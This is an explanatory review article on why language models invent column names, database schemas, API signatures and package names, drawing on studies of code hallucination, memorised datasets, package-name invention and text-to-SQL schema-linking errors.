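# Why language models invent column names, schemas and API signatures instead of reading the real ones

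## What does it mean for a model to invent a detail of a file, table or library?

A large language model is a program that produces likely next words for a given text. Programmers and analysts use these models to write code for a particular table, database, file or software library. The code has to use the object's real names, but often it does not. For example, the model may refer to a column that the table lacks, pass a function a parameter that it does not accept, or import a package that does not exist. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, a word they also apply to false statements in ordinary prose. Here, an artefact is any structured object that a model works on, and a structural detail is a name or form that the artefact defines, such as a column, table, field, function, parameter or package name.

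In *DataSciBench*, a benchmark of 222 data-science tasks, Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2025) wanted to use a version of the penguins dataset with some of its columns removed. The dataset is a small public table of animal measurements, common in tutorials. GPT-4o still wrote code that processed the removed columns. The researchers suspect that models have memorised some well-known public datasets. They also found that a model asked to merge two CSV files (tables stored as plain text) may assume a shared column without checking which columns the files contain.

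Both observations come from a list of problems that the team encountered while writing test cases. The list gives no rates, and the team solved most of the problems by rewording its prompts. The researchers also don't report whether the shortened list of columns was in GPT-4o's context, and the diagnosis depends on that.

### How a model comes to write a name

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. If a column name consists of the tokens t1 to tn, and c stands for everything that precedes it, then

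P(name | c) = P(t1 | c) × P(t2 | c, t1) × … × P(tn | c, t1, …, tn−1)

Every factor in this product depends on both the context and the learned expectation. The context is all the text available to the model when it writes the next token, including any files and tool results it has already read. The learned expectation is what training makes the model predict about an artefact before it has read that artefact. In papers it is called a "prior", or "parametric knowledge" because it is stored in the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model uses both in the same calculation, and it has no separate step for looking a name up unless the software around it provides one.

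In TPC-H, a public benchmark database about a supply chain, the correct column name can differ from the one a model is likely to produce. Its column names start with a prefix for their table, so the date column of the table ORDERS is `O_ORDERDATE`. Queries commonly abbreviate the table to `O`, which makes the full reference `O.O_ORDERDATE`. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) lists `O.ORDERDATE` and `O.ORDER_DATE` as common model outputs for this reference. Both follow the way people usually name such a column, but Oracle's database software rejects them because it accepts only an exact match. The repeated `O` makes the correct reference look odd, but a column list in the context should make it more probable because the model can copy the column name.

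Nothing in a model's output marks a name as read or guessed. A correct name copied from a column list looks the same as one recalled from training, and a wrong guess looks just as well formed. Token probabilities don't distinguish these cases reliably, because a name can be very probable either because the context contains it or because thousands of similar programs did. *ConDABench* (2025), a benchmark for conversational data analysis, attributes hallucinated data insights to training that rewards fluent text without checking whether it is true, though it offers this as an explanation and not as an experimental result. To find out whether a name is grounded, meaning traceable to something the model has read, someone has to compare the output with a record of what the model had read.

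### Three situations

The same wrong name can arise in three situations, which differ in what the model could have known:

- Unavailable: the artefact is not in the context and the model has no means of reading it.
- Unopened: the model could read the artefact, for instance with a tool that opens files, but writes the name before doing so.
- Overridden: the relevant part of the artefact is in the context, and the model writes something else.

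In ordinary chat, the model sometimes has no access to the file a user asks about. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) studied conversations that people held in 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through an interface without file upload, web access or tools, in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*. If a user wanted code for a spreadsheet on their own computer and did not type out its column names, the model could not read them. In 450 of the conversations, a prompt appeared to assume an ability that the assistant lacked, such as web access or running code, and the assistant refused outright in only a minority of them.

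A model can open a file, table or library instead of guessing its details only if it runs as an agent, that is, in a loop in which it can call tools. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes 30 runs in which Granite 4 Small had to answer a question from a database. Even in the five runs that succeeded, the agent guessed the table names and the schema (the list of a database's tables, their columns and the links between them) before it discovered the real schema.

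*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of an overridden detail. A task description stated that `register_value` was a key in a dictionary, a structure that pairs keys with values, but DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a small open model for code, used it as a value. The researchers think the model may have inferred the meaning from the name alone. A contradiction between the context and what a model has learned to expect is called a knowledge conflict.

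The penguins code could belong to any of the three cases. If GPT-4o had no access to the shortened table, it could only work from memory. If it could have loaded the file first, it skipped that step. If its prompt listed the remaining columns, its code contradicted the prompt. Each case needs a different fix. Supplying the table would help in the first case but not in the last, where the model already has that information.

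A single "hallucination rate" hides how much the results depend on whether the model was given the schema. Mishra and colleagues put 500 questions about TPC-H to GPT-4o-mini and ran the resulting queries on a live Oracle database. The share of queries that returned the correct result rose from 2.2% without the schema to 62.0% when the prompt included a hand-written description of it, with the same model and questions. An evaluation that drew half its questions from each condition would give a success rate of about 32%, which describes neither condition. The size of the gap is specific to this small model and this schema, which has unusual prefixes, and would probably be smaller for a database with plainer names.

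### How researchers have sorted these errors

In 2024 two groups set out to classify hallucinations in generated code by reading many samples. Both started from a scheme for ordinary text, which sorts hallucinations by whether they conflict with the user's input, the surrounding context or facts about the world.

Liu and colleagues first worked with short, self-contained problems. The figures below come from a later revision of their study, which covers 3,120 programs that five models wrote for HumanEval, a set of stand-alone Python functions, and CoderEval, which takes its functions from real Python and Java projects. At least two people labelled each program. They counted only direct and obvious conflicts with the task, the surrounding code or real-world knowledge as hallucinations, and excluded plain syntax errors and faulty reasoning.

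Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) objected in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* that stand-alone functions leave out most of what makes real projects difficult, since about 70% of functions in open-source projects depend on code defined elsewhere. They had six models write ten solutions to each of CoderEval's 230 Python tasks.

| Study | What the code conflicts with | Share of hallucinations | Subtypes where invented names mostly fall |
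|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Task requirements | 39.6% | |
| | Other parts of the code | 25.5% | Undefined variables, 16.9% |
| | Real-world knowledge | 34.9% | Library or project knowledge, 26.0% |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Task requirements | 43.5% | |
| | Public facts, such as how a library works | 31.9% | API knowledge, 20.4% |
| | Facts specific to the project | 24.6% | Dependencies, 11.3%; data, settings and other non-code resources, 12.4% |

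API in the table stands for application programming interface, the set of functions that a library offers to other programs. An API signature is a function's name and the parameters it accepts. In one example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the model CodeGen picked the right Python function for a span of time, `datetime.timedelta()`, but gave it a `year` parameter, which the function does not have. In another, the model PanGu-α called `generate_default_schema()` in a project where the function was named `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`. The researchers classify the first error under API knowledge, because anyone can look up the Python documentation, and the second under dependencies, because only the project's own files contain the correct name.

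The totals are similar, but the studies define their categories differently. Liu and colleagues count a missing project function as a gap in library or project knowledge, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues count it as a dependency conflict, along with undefined variables. The subtypes also cover more than invented names. API knowledge, for example, includes missing checks and poor exception handling. Adding up the right-hand column therefore doesn't show how often models invent structural details. The percentages are also shares of the hallucinations found, not of the programs written. Liu and colleagues found at least one hallucination in 1,134 of their 3,120 programs, or 36%.

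Both schemes sort errors by what the code contradicts, not by whether the model could have read the right answer. Liu and colleagues gave the models a short role description and the task; Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave them a description and a function signature. Neither prompt contained the rest of the project, so the models made most of the project-specific errors without access to the artefact. Liu and colleagues note that models without the necessary context "end up making guesses". They tested this with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B by adding related code from the project to the prompt. In a sample of 144 tasks, the number of programs with hallucinations fell from 62 to 29.

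The models in these studies are now old, and some were very small even for their time, so the shares are best treated as historical figures. Researchers have still not settled on a shared vocabulary. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), a case study from the car industry, found no universally accepted taxonomy. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) merges the earlier categories into a new taxonomy, with a separate class for errors about the environment in which the code runs.

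### Invented names and real but wrong ones

Whether the wrong name exists matters more to anyone who has to use the code. An invented name usually stops the program. In Python, according to *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026), a non-existent library causes a "module not found" error, a non-existent function causes an attribute or import error, and a wrong parameter causes a type error. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of code hallucinations, includes the line `from Pillow import Image`. The library is called Pillow, but programs must import it as `PIL`, so Python halts at once.

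Invented columns behave in much the same way. In *PlanCompiler* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote multi-step data programs, some of which failed because they required a column, such as `OrderID`, that the file didn't have. Errors of this kind made up about a fifth of the model's 98 failures. In *EcoTable* (2026), a system for combining tables, the software had automatically named a new column `Full_Address_part_1`, but the code for the next step referred to `Address`. Not every invented column causes an error. In pandas, the usual Python library for tables, reading a missing column raises an error, but assigning values to one silently creates it.

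Using a real but wrong name often causes no error. In the Granite runs, the agent eventually saw the schema. When asked how many orders were above a given amount, it still filtered on `ORD_ID`, the order number, instead of `ORD_AMT`, the order amount. Both columns exist and hold numbers, so the database returned a count. The same agent also guessed at values inside a column. It filtered a region column for "SW" without checking how the table wrote its regions, got zero rows, and reported zero. Similarly, merging two files on an assumed common column fails if one file lacks that column, but if both have a column of that name with different meanings, the merge runs and matches the wrong rows.

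A real name used in the wrong place falls between the two. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), which describes a checker for code migrated from an old API to a new one, separates "invented members", methods that exist nowhere, from "misplaced members", valid methods called on the wrong kind of object. Similarly, a database query can refer to a column that exists, but in a different table from the one named in the query. Mishra and colleagues catch this error by checking each column reference against the columns of the table it points to.

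Their full system, SAL, reads the real schema from the database, puts it in the prompt, and checks and repairs column names before the query runs. It cut the share of queries that failed to run from 97.6% to 2.6%, but only 62.6% returned the right result, so about 35% ran and were wrong. That 35% includes every kind of mistake, such as faulty logic, so it doesn't measure how often the model chose the wrong column. But it does show that running without error is weak evidence that a query is correct. Checking names can also miss wrong queries. The researchers score each query by the fraction of its column references that do not exist in the table they point to, so a query that wrongly filters on `ORD_ID` instead of `ORD_AMT` would get a perfect score.

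Small error rates per name also add up, because a program generally needs all its names to be right. Suppose, for illustration, that a script refers to columns 20 times and each reference has an independent 98% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. With 50 references it falls to about 36%. To get all 20 right in 95% of scripts, the model would have to get about 99.7% of individual references right. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that misses the prefix convention of TPC-H will probably miss it in column after column, so errors cluster in some scripts. With the same 98% average, such clustering would leave more than 67% of scripts free of errors, and the faulty ones would contain several wrong names each.

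## Why are invented names so plausible, and why do they recur?

When a model has no access to a schema or library, its context contains the request and perhaps some code, but not the real names. The request indicates what a name should mean, and the model forms the name from conventions it learned in training. Most names in training text follow these conventions, so a name that fits them gets a high probability. Whether the name is real affects that probability only indirectly, because people write about real packages and functions far more often than imaginary ones.

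*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gives an example from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. When asked for a component that collects traces and metrics, two kinds of data about a running program, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loads three packages from OpenTelemetry, a project for monitoring software. The packages `@opentelemetry/sdk-metrics` and `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http` exist, but `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger` does not. OpenTelemetry has 170 real packages under the same prefix, one of the two real names also has "exporter" after the prefix, and Jaeger is a real tool for viewing traces, so each token in the false name is a likely continuation of the ones before it.

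Churilov suggests two ways training text could produce such errors. First, models may extend a convention too far. The web framework Ember, for instance, has modules with names such as `@ember/service` that look like separate packages, but Ember ships them only inside its main package. Second, tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name or by the name that programs import, as when programs import Pillow as `PIL`, and models may repeat that name in an install command. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has traced the invented names to particular training texts.

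### Tables that models have memorised

Models can memorise the contents of well-known tables during training, as well as learning a naming style. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recall of 11 datasets. They checked whether each model could list the column names and whether, given rows from the start of the file or from a random position, it could reproduce the next ones word for word. Measurements and other irregular values are almost impossible to guess, so an exact continuation is strong evidence that the model has memorised the text.

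Six of the datasets had been freely available online before 2021, including Iris (flower measurements) and Titanic (ship passengers). Both models could list the column names of all six and continue their opening rows. For some, they could also continue rows from the middle of the file. GPT-4 reproduced the whole Iris table when given only the first few rows. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised rows beyond the opening ones in the Adult census dataset or a table of Californian housing.

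A model can reproduce a dataset's column names without being able to reproduce its rows. Both models could list the columns of a dataset that the credit company FICO released only to people who registered for it, but a version of GPT-4 completed 1 of 25 rows correctly, compared with 22 of 25 for Iris. The same version could also list the columns of Spaceship Titanic, a dataset from 2022, but showed no memory of its rows. This is likely because programs and tutorials name a table's columns without printing its contents.

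Bordt and colleagues then tested five open models, from OLMo 7B to Llama 3.1 405B, on seven of the tables. Almost all showed some memory of the most popular tables, but usually only of the opening rows. These models date from 2024 or earlier. A failed test is also only weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised a table, since a different prompt may bring out the text.

A memorised table gives the model a complete set of column names. If a user's copy is missing some of those columns or has different names for them, the model's code will look consistent but fail. This could explain why GPT-4o used the removed penguins columns, although that dataset was not among the 11. Memory can also affect answers when the prompt contains data. Bordt and colleagues gave models 20 example rows and asked them to predict a missing value in another row. Small changes to the digits and the format lowered accuracy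 by an average of 6 percentage points on the memorised datasets and had no effect on the new ones.

### Frequent and rare functions

Most artefacts are less famous than Iris, and models have seen some of them much more often than others. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) measures how this affects function calls. Its benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 Python tasks, each requiring a particular function from AWS or Azure, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Each prompt contains the imports, some variables and a comment describing what the call should do, and stops just before the call.

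To estimate how often a model had seen each function, the researchers counted definitions and calls with the function's name in the relevant files of The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code for training models. They classed functions with up to 10 occurrences as low frequency, those with 11 to 100 as medium, and those with more as high. The count is a fairly direct measure for the StarCoder2 models, which were trained on this collection, but only a proxy for GPT-4o, whose training data are not public.

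The researchers then built a stub for each function, an empty copy with the same signature. A call counts as valid if Python can match its arguments to the stub. An invalid call may name a function that does not exist, name the wrong real function, or give the right function the wrong parameters, so the results cover more than invented names.

All 12 models did much better on frequent functions. GPT-4o made valid calls in 93.7% of the high-frequency tasks, 78.7% of the medium ones and 38.6% of the low ones. DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, a much smaller model, fell from 79.0% to 5.2%. Larger models improved mainly on rare functions. DeepSeekCoder-33B was about 11 points better than the 1.3B version on frequent functions and about 30 points better on rare ones. The study compares existing functions and doesn't vary how often a model sees the same one, so rare functions could also be harder for other reasons.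 The researchers tried to limit this problem by choosing a varied set of functions in each group.

### What documentation changed

Jain and colleagues next gave the models documentation. Each model first drafted the call, and a search program used the draft to find documentation for similar functions. The software then added this documentation to the prompt, and the model tried again.

They first tested which parts of the documentation help, using StarCoder2-3B and a search that always found the right function. Without documentation, 41.8% of the model's calls were valid. Adding only the function's name raised this to 52.7%, since the model still had to guess the rest of the signature. Adding the name and a list of parameters raised it to 86.8%. The full documentation gave 88.8% but took about 685 tokens per task, compared with 53 for the name and parameters.

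Real searches also return the wrong page, and in the main experiment the search found the right function only half the time. The table shows the percentage of valid calls for three of the models. In the "selective" rows, the software added documentation only if the draft named a nonexistent function or the model gave some part of the name a probability below 0.8.

| Model | Documentation | High frequency | Medium | Low frequency | All tasks |
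|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B | None | 88.8 | 57.3 | 24.7 | 53.7 |
| | Always | 69.8 | 58.7 | 49.4 | 58.4 |
| | Selective | 88.8 | 58.7 | 46.4 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | None | 90.2 | 70.0 | 34.8 | 61.6 |
| | Always | 69.3 | 64.0 | 51.3 | 60.3 |
| | Selective | 86.8 | 71.3 | 55.4 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | None | 93.7 | 78.7 | 38.6 | 66.4 |
| | Always | 54.6 | 53.3 | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| | Selective | 94.1 | 82.0 | 55.4 | 74.6 |

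Unreliable documentation helped the models with rare functions but hurt them with frequent ones, which they usually got right without it. GPT-4o lost 39 points on frequent functions. With documentation always present, it scored close to 50% in all three groups, which was also how often the search found the right page. This would be expected if GPT-4o nearly always used the function described in its prompt, right or wrong, though the researchers did not test this explanation. With StarCoder2-3B, documentation hurt results on frequent functions unless the search was right more than 80% of the time.

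The selective method worked because a model's probabilities partly indicate whether its call is correct. For GPT-4o, the method added documentation in 3.4% of the high-frequency tasks and 50.6% of the low-frequency ones. But without documentation, GPT-4o got 61.4% of the low-frequency calls wrong, so in at least 10.8% of those tasks it drafted a wrong call even though it named a real function and gave every part of the name a probability of 0.8 or more.

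### How often models invent packages

Package names are easier to check than function calls, since a public registry lists them all. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested 16 models, 14 of them in both Python and JavaScript. Half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and the other half were programming tasks that a Llama 2 model wrote from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples.

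The researchers collected package names from any install commands in the answers. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which the original task would need. They compared the names with lists of all packages on npm and on PyPI, the Python registry, from 10 January 2024. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% were not on the lists, including 205,474 different invented names.

The three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, while the open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate overall, 3.59%. The smallest DeepSeek model had the lowest rate among the open models, 13.63%, so size alone does not explain the differences.

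As with cloud functions, models made more errors on less familiar material. All 16 invented more Python packages, by about 10% on average, when a question or package had become popular only in the previous year. Models that recommended a wider variety of packages also tended to invent more. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found a similar pattern in code from real chatbot conversations. The module names that appeared in hundreds of code snippets were all real, and each invented name appeared fewer than 50 times.

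### Why the same names return

Many invented package names recur when the same prompt is run again, which suggests they are not random slips. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. Of the invented names, 43% appeared in all ten reruns and 39% in none.

A single recurrence rate can't explain both figures. Suppose every invented name had the same chance p of reappearing in each rerun, independently of the other reruns. For 43% of names to reappear in all ten, p would have to be about 0.92, since 0.92^10 is roughly 0.43. But the chance that a name never reappeared would then be 0.08^10, or about one in a hundred billion. Given the same prompt, a model must therefore write some invented names almost every time and others only rarely.

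Experiments that change how software picks tokens support this. A setting called temperature controls how often the software chooses less likely tokens. Higher temperatures led to more invented packages, and at the highest settings the open models invented more packages than they named correctly. But forbidding unlikely tokens raised the rate slightly, by 1.16% on average. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named under ordinary sampling were invented. When the software always took the most likely token, the rate was still 19.3%. Random sampling therefore accounts for some invented packages, but most remain without it.

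Repetition shows that these errors are systematic. An invented name is often the one that training has made most likely for the prompt, so producing it is not a malfunction. Asking the same question again can expose an invented name that the model produces only rarely, but getting the same name repeatedly is little evidence that it exists.

The repetition test covered only Python and four models, and every rerun repeated the original prompt word for word, so it can't show whether a name would recur if the request were worded differently. It also doesn't identify which training text caused the expectation, and Spracklen and colleagues describe the precise causes as an open question.

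### How close invented names are to real ones

Spracklen and colleagues also measured how far each of 76,489 invented Python names was from the nearest real one, using Levenshtein distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into another. Most of the invented names do not seem to be misspellings, since only 13.4% were one or two characters away from a real package, while 37.9% were three to five away and 48.6% were six or more.

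The researchers suggest that names with an edit distance of ten or more probably have no theme in common. But edit distance is a poor measure of whether two names are related. In another of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded `@opentelemetry/auto`, which does not exist, and on the next line `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, which does. The invented name is a shortened version of the real one, yet the distance between them is 22. A model can build a name entirely from familiar parts and still be far from any real package by this measure.

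Some invented names come from another language or system. Of the invented Python packages, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages. Only 0.17% of the names belonged to packages that had disappeared from the registry, though the researchers had expected many more.

### Newer models and shared names

The models in that study date from early 2024 or before. Churilov ran the same prompts in April 2026 on five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first versions of the paper reported that between 4.62% and 6.10% of package mentions were invented, and that all five models had invented the same 127 names.

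Those figures relied on the package lists that Spracklen and colleagues had collected in January 2024, so a package published after that date counted as invented. In a later version, Churilov checked the names against the live registries and corrected other errors. The rates fell to between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini), and the number of shared names fell to 104.

The old lists were a smaller problem than expected. Across the five models, the count of invented mentions fell from 7,955 to 6,363. Of the mentions removed, 299 referred to packages that already existed when the model named them, and 906 were correct import names of real packages, which the earlier versions had mistaken for package names. Similarly, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* would have reported a Python rate of 32.3% instead of 24.7% if it had counted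 modules that come with Python as invented packages.

It is hard to say how much models have improved since 2024. The corrected rates are far below the 21.7% of the older open models, and DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, now does about as well as the commercial models. But the best result, 3.63%, is almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%. The methods also differ, since Spracklen and colleagues asked the models to list packages, while Churilov took names from import statements and install commands. GPT-5.4-mini refused almost a third of the prompts, which may have changed its rate. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them.

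Counting distinct invented names can understate how often models invent the same ones. By that count, 81% of the invented names in the 2024 study came from only one of the 16 models, which suggested that each model makes its own mistakes. In Churilov's data, the 104 shared names are less than 5% of the 2,282 invented names, but they make up 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. Each appears about 26 times on average, compared with fewer than twice for the others. Just over half of the shared names are one character away from a real package, so the most common inventions are closer to real names than the typical one in the 2024 study.

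Models from different companies can therefore invent the same wrong name, probably because they learned from similar public text. Churilov measured the overlap between pairs of models by dividing the number of names that both had invented by the number that either had invented. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini scored highest, at 0.34, while the two Claude models scored only 0.18, so models from the same company do not necessarily overlap more. It is unclear from the data whether a high score reflects shared training data or similar naming habits. Checking one model's suggestion by asking another is also risky, because the second may invent the same name.

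*WildCode Revisited*, however, found that each of the 21 JavaScript packages invented by the newer models in its sample of real conversations appeared only once. The sample had little chance of catching repeats because it contained so few invented names and users asked about many different things. Churilov gave the same 39,969 prompts to all five models, which makes shared names much easier to find.

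Recurring names are also a security risk because attackers register them. Within about six months of Churilov's test, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malware.

### Whether models recognise their own inventions

A model that invents a package can often identify it as invented when asked directly. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mix of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek were right more than 75% of the time about names from their own answers. CodeLlama did worse because it called most names valid. A model can therefore have some information about which packages exist and still write a false name in code.

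The wording of the question matters, because a request that assumes a package exists is very different from one that asks whether it does. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user with a deadline asked how to load settings with an npm package that does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2 explained how to install and configure it and added a security tip. Of the 17 models in the study, 16 accepted the false name. This is a single prompt, chosen as an illustration, and the user supplied the name.

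Spracklen and colleagues tried three ways to reduce invented packages. In self-refinement, which used the models' ability to recognise inventions, the model judged each package it had named and, if it rejected any, wrote a new answer, up to five times. In retrieval, the software searched for real packages related to the task and added five suggestions to the prompt. In fine-tuning, the researchers trained the models further on answers from the main experiment, after removing the invented packages. The table gives the share of packages that were invented.

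| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Self-refinement | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Self-refinement barely helped CodeLlama, as expected, since the model classifies most names as valid. Fine-tuning had the largest effect because it changes the learned expectation, but it also made the models worse at writing code in general. On HumanEval, the share of problems that DeepSeek solved on the first attempt fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%.

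Retrieval adds real names to the prompt without changing the model. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, it reduced the package hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. A short list of suggestions may not include the package that a task needs, so the remaining errors do not show that the models ignored correct information.

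## Do models misread a schema that is in the prompt?

Text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query, is a good test of whether models use the names they are given. The prompt usually contains the schema, and a program can check every name in the query against it. Most studies measure execution accuracy, the share of generated queries that return the same result as a reference query. Many use BIRD, a public benchmark of large, realistic databases. Its development set has 1,534 questions about 11 databases.

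Models do misread schemas that are in the prompt. In the most recent experiments, though, most of the errors are about how the tables are related, and few involve invented names.

### Schema linking

Before a model can write a query, it has to work out which tables and columns the question refers to. Researchers call this step schema linking. Qu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Before Generation, Align it!*, distinguish it from logical synthesis, which turns the chosen tables and columns into a query with the right logic. One of their examples uses a database of trading cards. A user wants to know the language of the translation of a 180-card set from the Ravnica block. The words of the question link to the schema as follows:

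| Part of the question | Column | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the translation | `language` | `set_translations` |
| 180 cards | `baseSetSize` | `sets` |
| Ravnica block | `block` | `sets` |

A correct query joins the two tables and reads `language` from `set_translations`. The wrong query in the example is `SELECT language FROM sets WHERE baseSetSize = 180 AND block = 'Ravnica'`. All its names are real, but `language` belongs to the other table, so the query contradicts the schema. It would be correct for a simpler database that stored each set's language and size in the same table. We can't tell from the example alone whether the model defaulted to such a design or failed to track which table held the column.

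### Kinds of error

Qu and colleagues sort the errors into six types, three for each step. The names have since passed into other studies.

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Schema contradiction | Reading `language` from the wrong table | 30% |
| Attribute overanalysis | Returning a player's height when the question asks only for the name | 49% |
| Value misrepresentation | Searching for `'M'` when the column contains `'Male'` | 24% |
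| Join redundancy | Joining a table that the answer does not need | 15% |
| Clause abuse | Adding an unnecessary `GROUP BY` | 25% |
| Mathematical delusion | Calling a `DIVIDE()` function that does not exist | 17% |

The shares add up to 160%, so a query can contain more than one type. The most common type, attribute overanalysis, involves real columns that the user did not ask for. Invented details can appear under schema contradiction, value misrepresentation and mathematical delusion, but the 30% for schema contradiction also includes misplaced columns like the one above. A list of columns doesn't show how the table writes its values, so a model that searches for `'M'` may have lacked the information that the table uses `'Male'`, rather than overriding it.

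Qu and colleagues believe that models make these errors because the separate steps are unfamiliar tasks. Models have seen a great deal of SQL in training but few exercises in schema linking. They therefore had the model write a draft query and took the tables and columns from it. The model then planned the logic in steps that resemble pandas code before writing the final query. On BIRD's development set, this raised GPT-4's execution accuracy from 46.4% to 56.2% with the benchmark's expert hints and from 30.9% to 50.6% without them. GPT-4 could therefore correctly answer some questions it had previously got wrong, even though it was given no more facts about the database. The method also included six worked examples for the logic step, so better linking may not explain the whole gain. These results are from 2024, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

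### Errors that return at later steps

A wrong final query doesn't show whether the model would have made the same mistake on a simpler question. Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026), in *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, tested this on 500 questions from a smaller version of BIRD. They used a parser to break each reference query into a series of shorter queries that still ran, each adding conditions or structure to the one before. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a question for each step, giving 1,384 question-query pairs.

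Five models released between 2023 and 2025 then answered the questions: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Execution accuracy on the final queries ranged from 32.8% for GPT-4o-mini to 42.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. A rule-based program labeled errors with the six types. The researchers call an error in the final query recurrent if the same type occurred at an earlier step, and emergent if it did not.

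Schema contradiction and clause abuse were the most common types of error. For most types, an error in the final query was more likely if the model had already made the same type of error earlier in the series. Schema contradiction was relatively likely to recur, while clause abuse was comparatively likely to appear for the first time in the final query. Early errors didn't necessarily cause later ones, because all the steps in a series use the same database and a confusing column could mislead the model every time.

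The researchers also ran a version in which the prompt included the earlier questions and the model's own answers. For most combinations of model and error type, old errors became more likely to return and new ones less likely to appear. Models may have been copying from their earlier queries, mistakes included, but we can't confirm this from the experiment. Average execution accuracy fell only slightly, from 38.3% to 37.6%.

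The rules behind these labels are broad. A query counts as a schema contradiction if it uses an unknown table or column, but also if it uses `table.*` to select every column in a table, which is valid SQL. Another rule flags backticks around names, a MySQL convention that fails in PostgreSQL, the database software used here. The rate of schema contradictions therefore doesn't show how often models invent names. Some errors may also come from poorly worded questions, because nobody compared the questions GPT-4o-mini wrote with questions written by people.

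### Changing the schema but not the question

If a model works from the schema in its prompt, its query should change when the schema does. *EvoSchema* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on BIRD by adding, removing, renaming, splitting and merging columns and tables. It kept the questions the same and adjusted the reference queries to match the new schemas. In a table of patients, for example, renaming turned `SEX` into `Gender`, and splitting turned `Birthday` into separate columns for the year, month and day.

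The researchers fine-tuned four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Code Llama, Mistral, Llama 3 and SQLCoder) on BIRD's original training data. They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without fine-tuning. All six models are now old. The table shows execution accuracy in per cent.

| Change to the schema | Questions | Four fine-tuned models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,068 | 55–59 | 47 |
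| Remove unneeded columns | 1,076 | 56–60 | 47 |
| Add columns | 846 | 52–57 | 46 |
| Rename columns | 947 | 49–56 | 45 |
| Split columns | 37 | 35–43 | 46 |
| Merge columns | 44 | 66–73 | 68 |
| Add tables | 1,014 | 37–40 | 48 |
| Rename tables | 1,063 | 52–56 | 47 |
| Split tables | 824 | 36–43 | 47 |
| Merge tables | 569 | 42–47 | 45 |

The rows cover different questions, because the team could only score questions whose reference query ran on the rebuilt database. The high scores for merged columns probably come from easier questions, since GPT-4 also did much better on them. For split columns, each question counts for 2.7 points.

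Renaming columns and tables did little harm. The fine-tuned models lost 2 to 6 points when columns were renamed and 2 to 4 when tables were, while GPT-4 lost 2 points for columns and none for tables. The test was fairly mild, though, because the new names were ordinary synonyms suggested by GPT-3.5. The software also chose the columns at random, so some of the renamed ones weren't needed for the answer.

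Changes to tables did much more damage to the fine-tuned models. Adding irrelevant tables lowered their scores by 18 to 20 points, splitting tables by 15 to 23, and merging them by 11 to 15. The researchers examined the errors and found that the models tended to join every table in the prompt. This had worked during fine-tuning because the prompts contained only the tables that each query needed. It is also a learned expectation, but about what prompts contain, not particular names.

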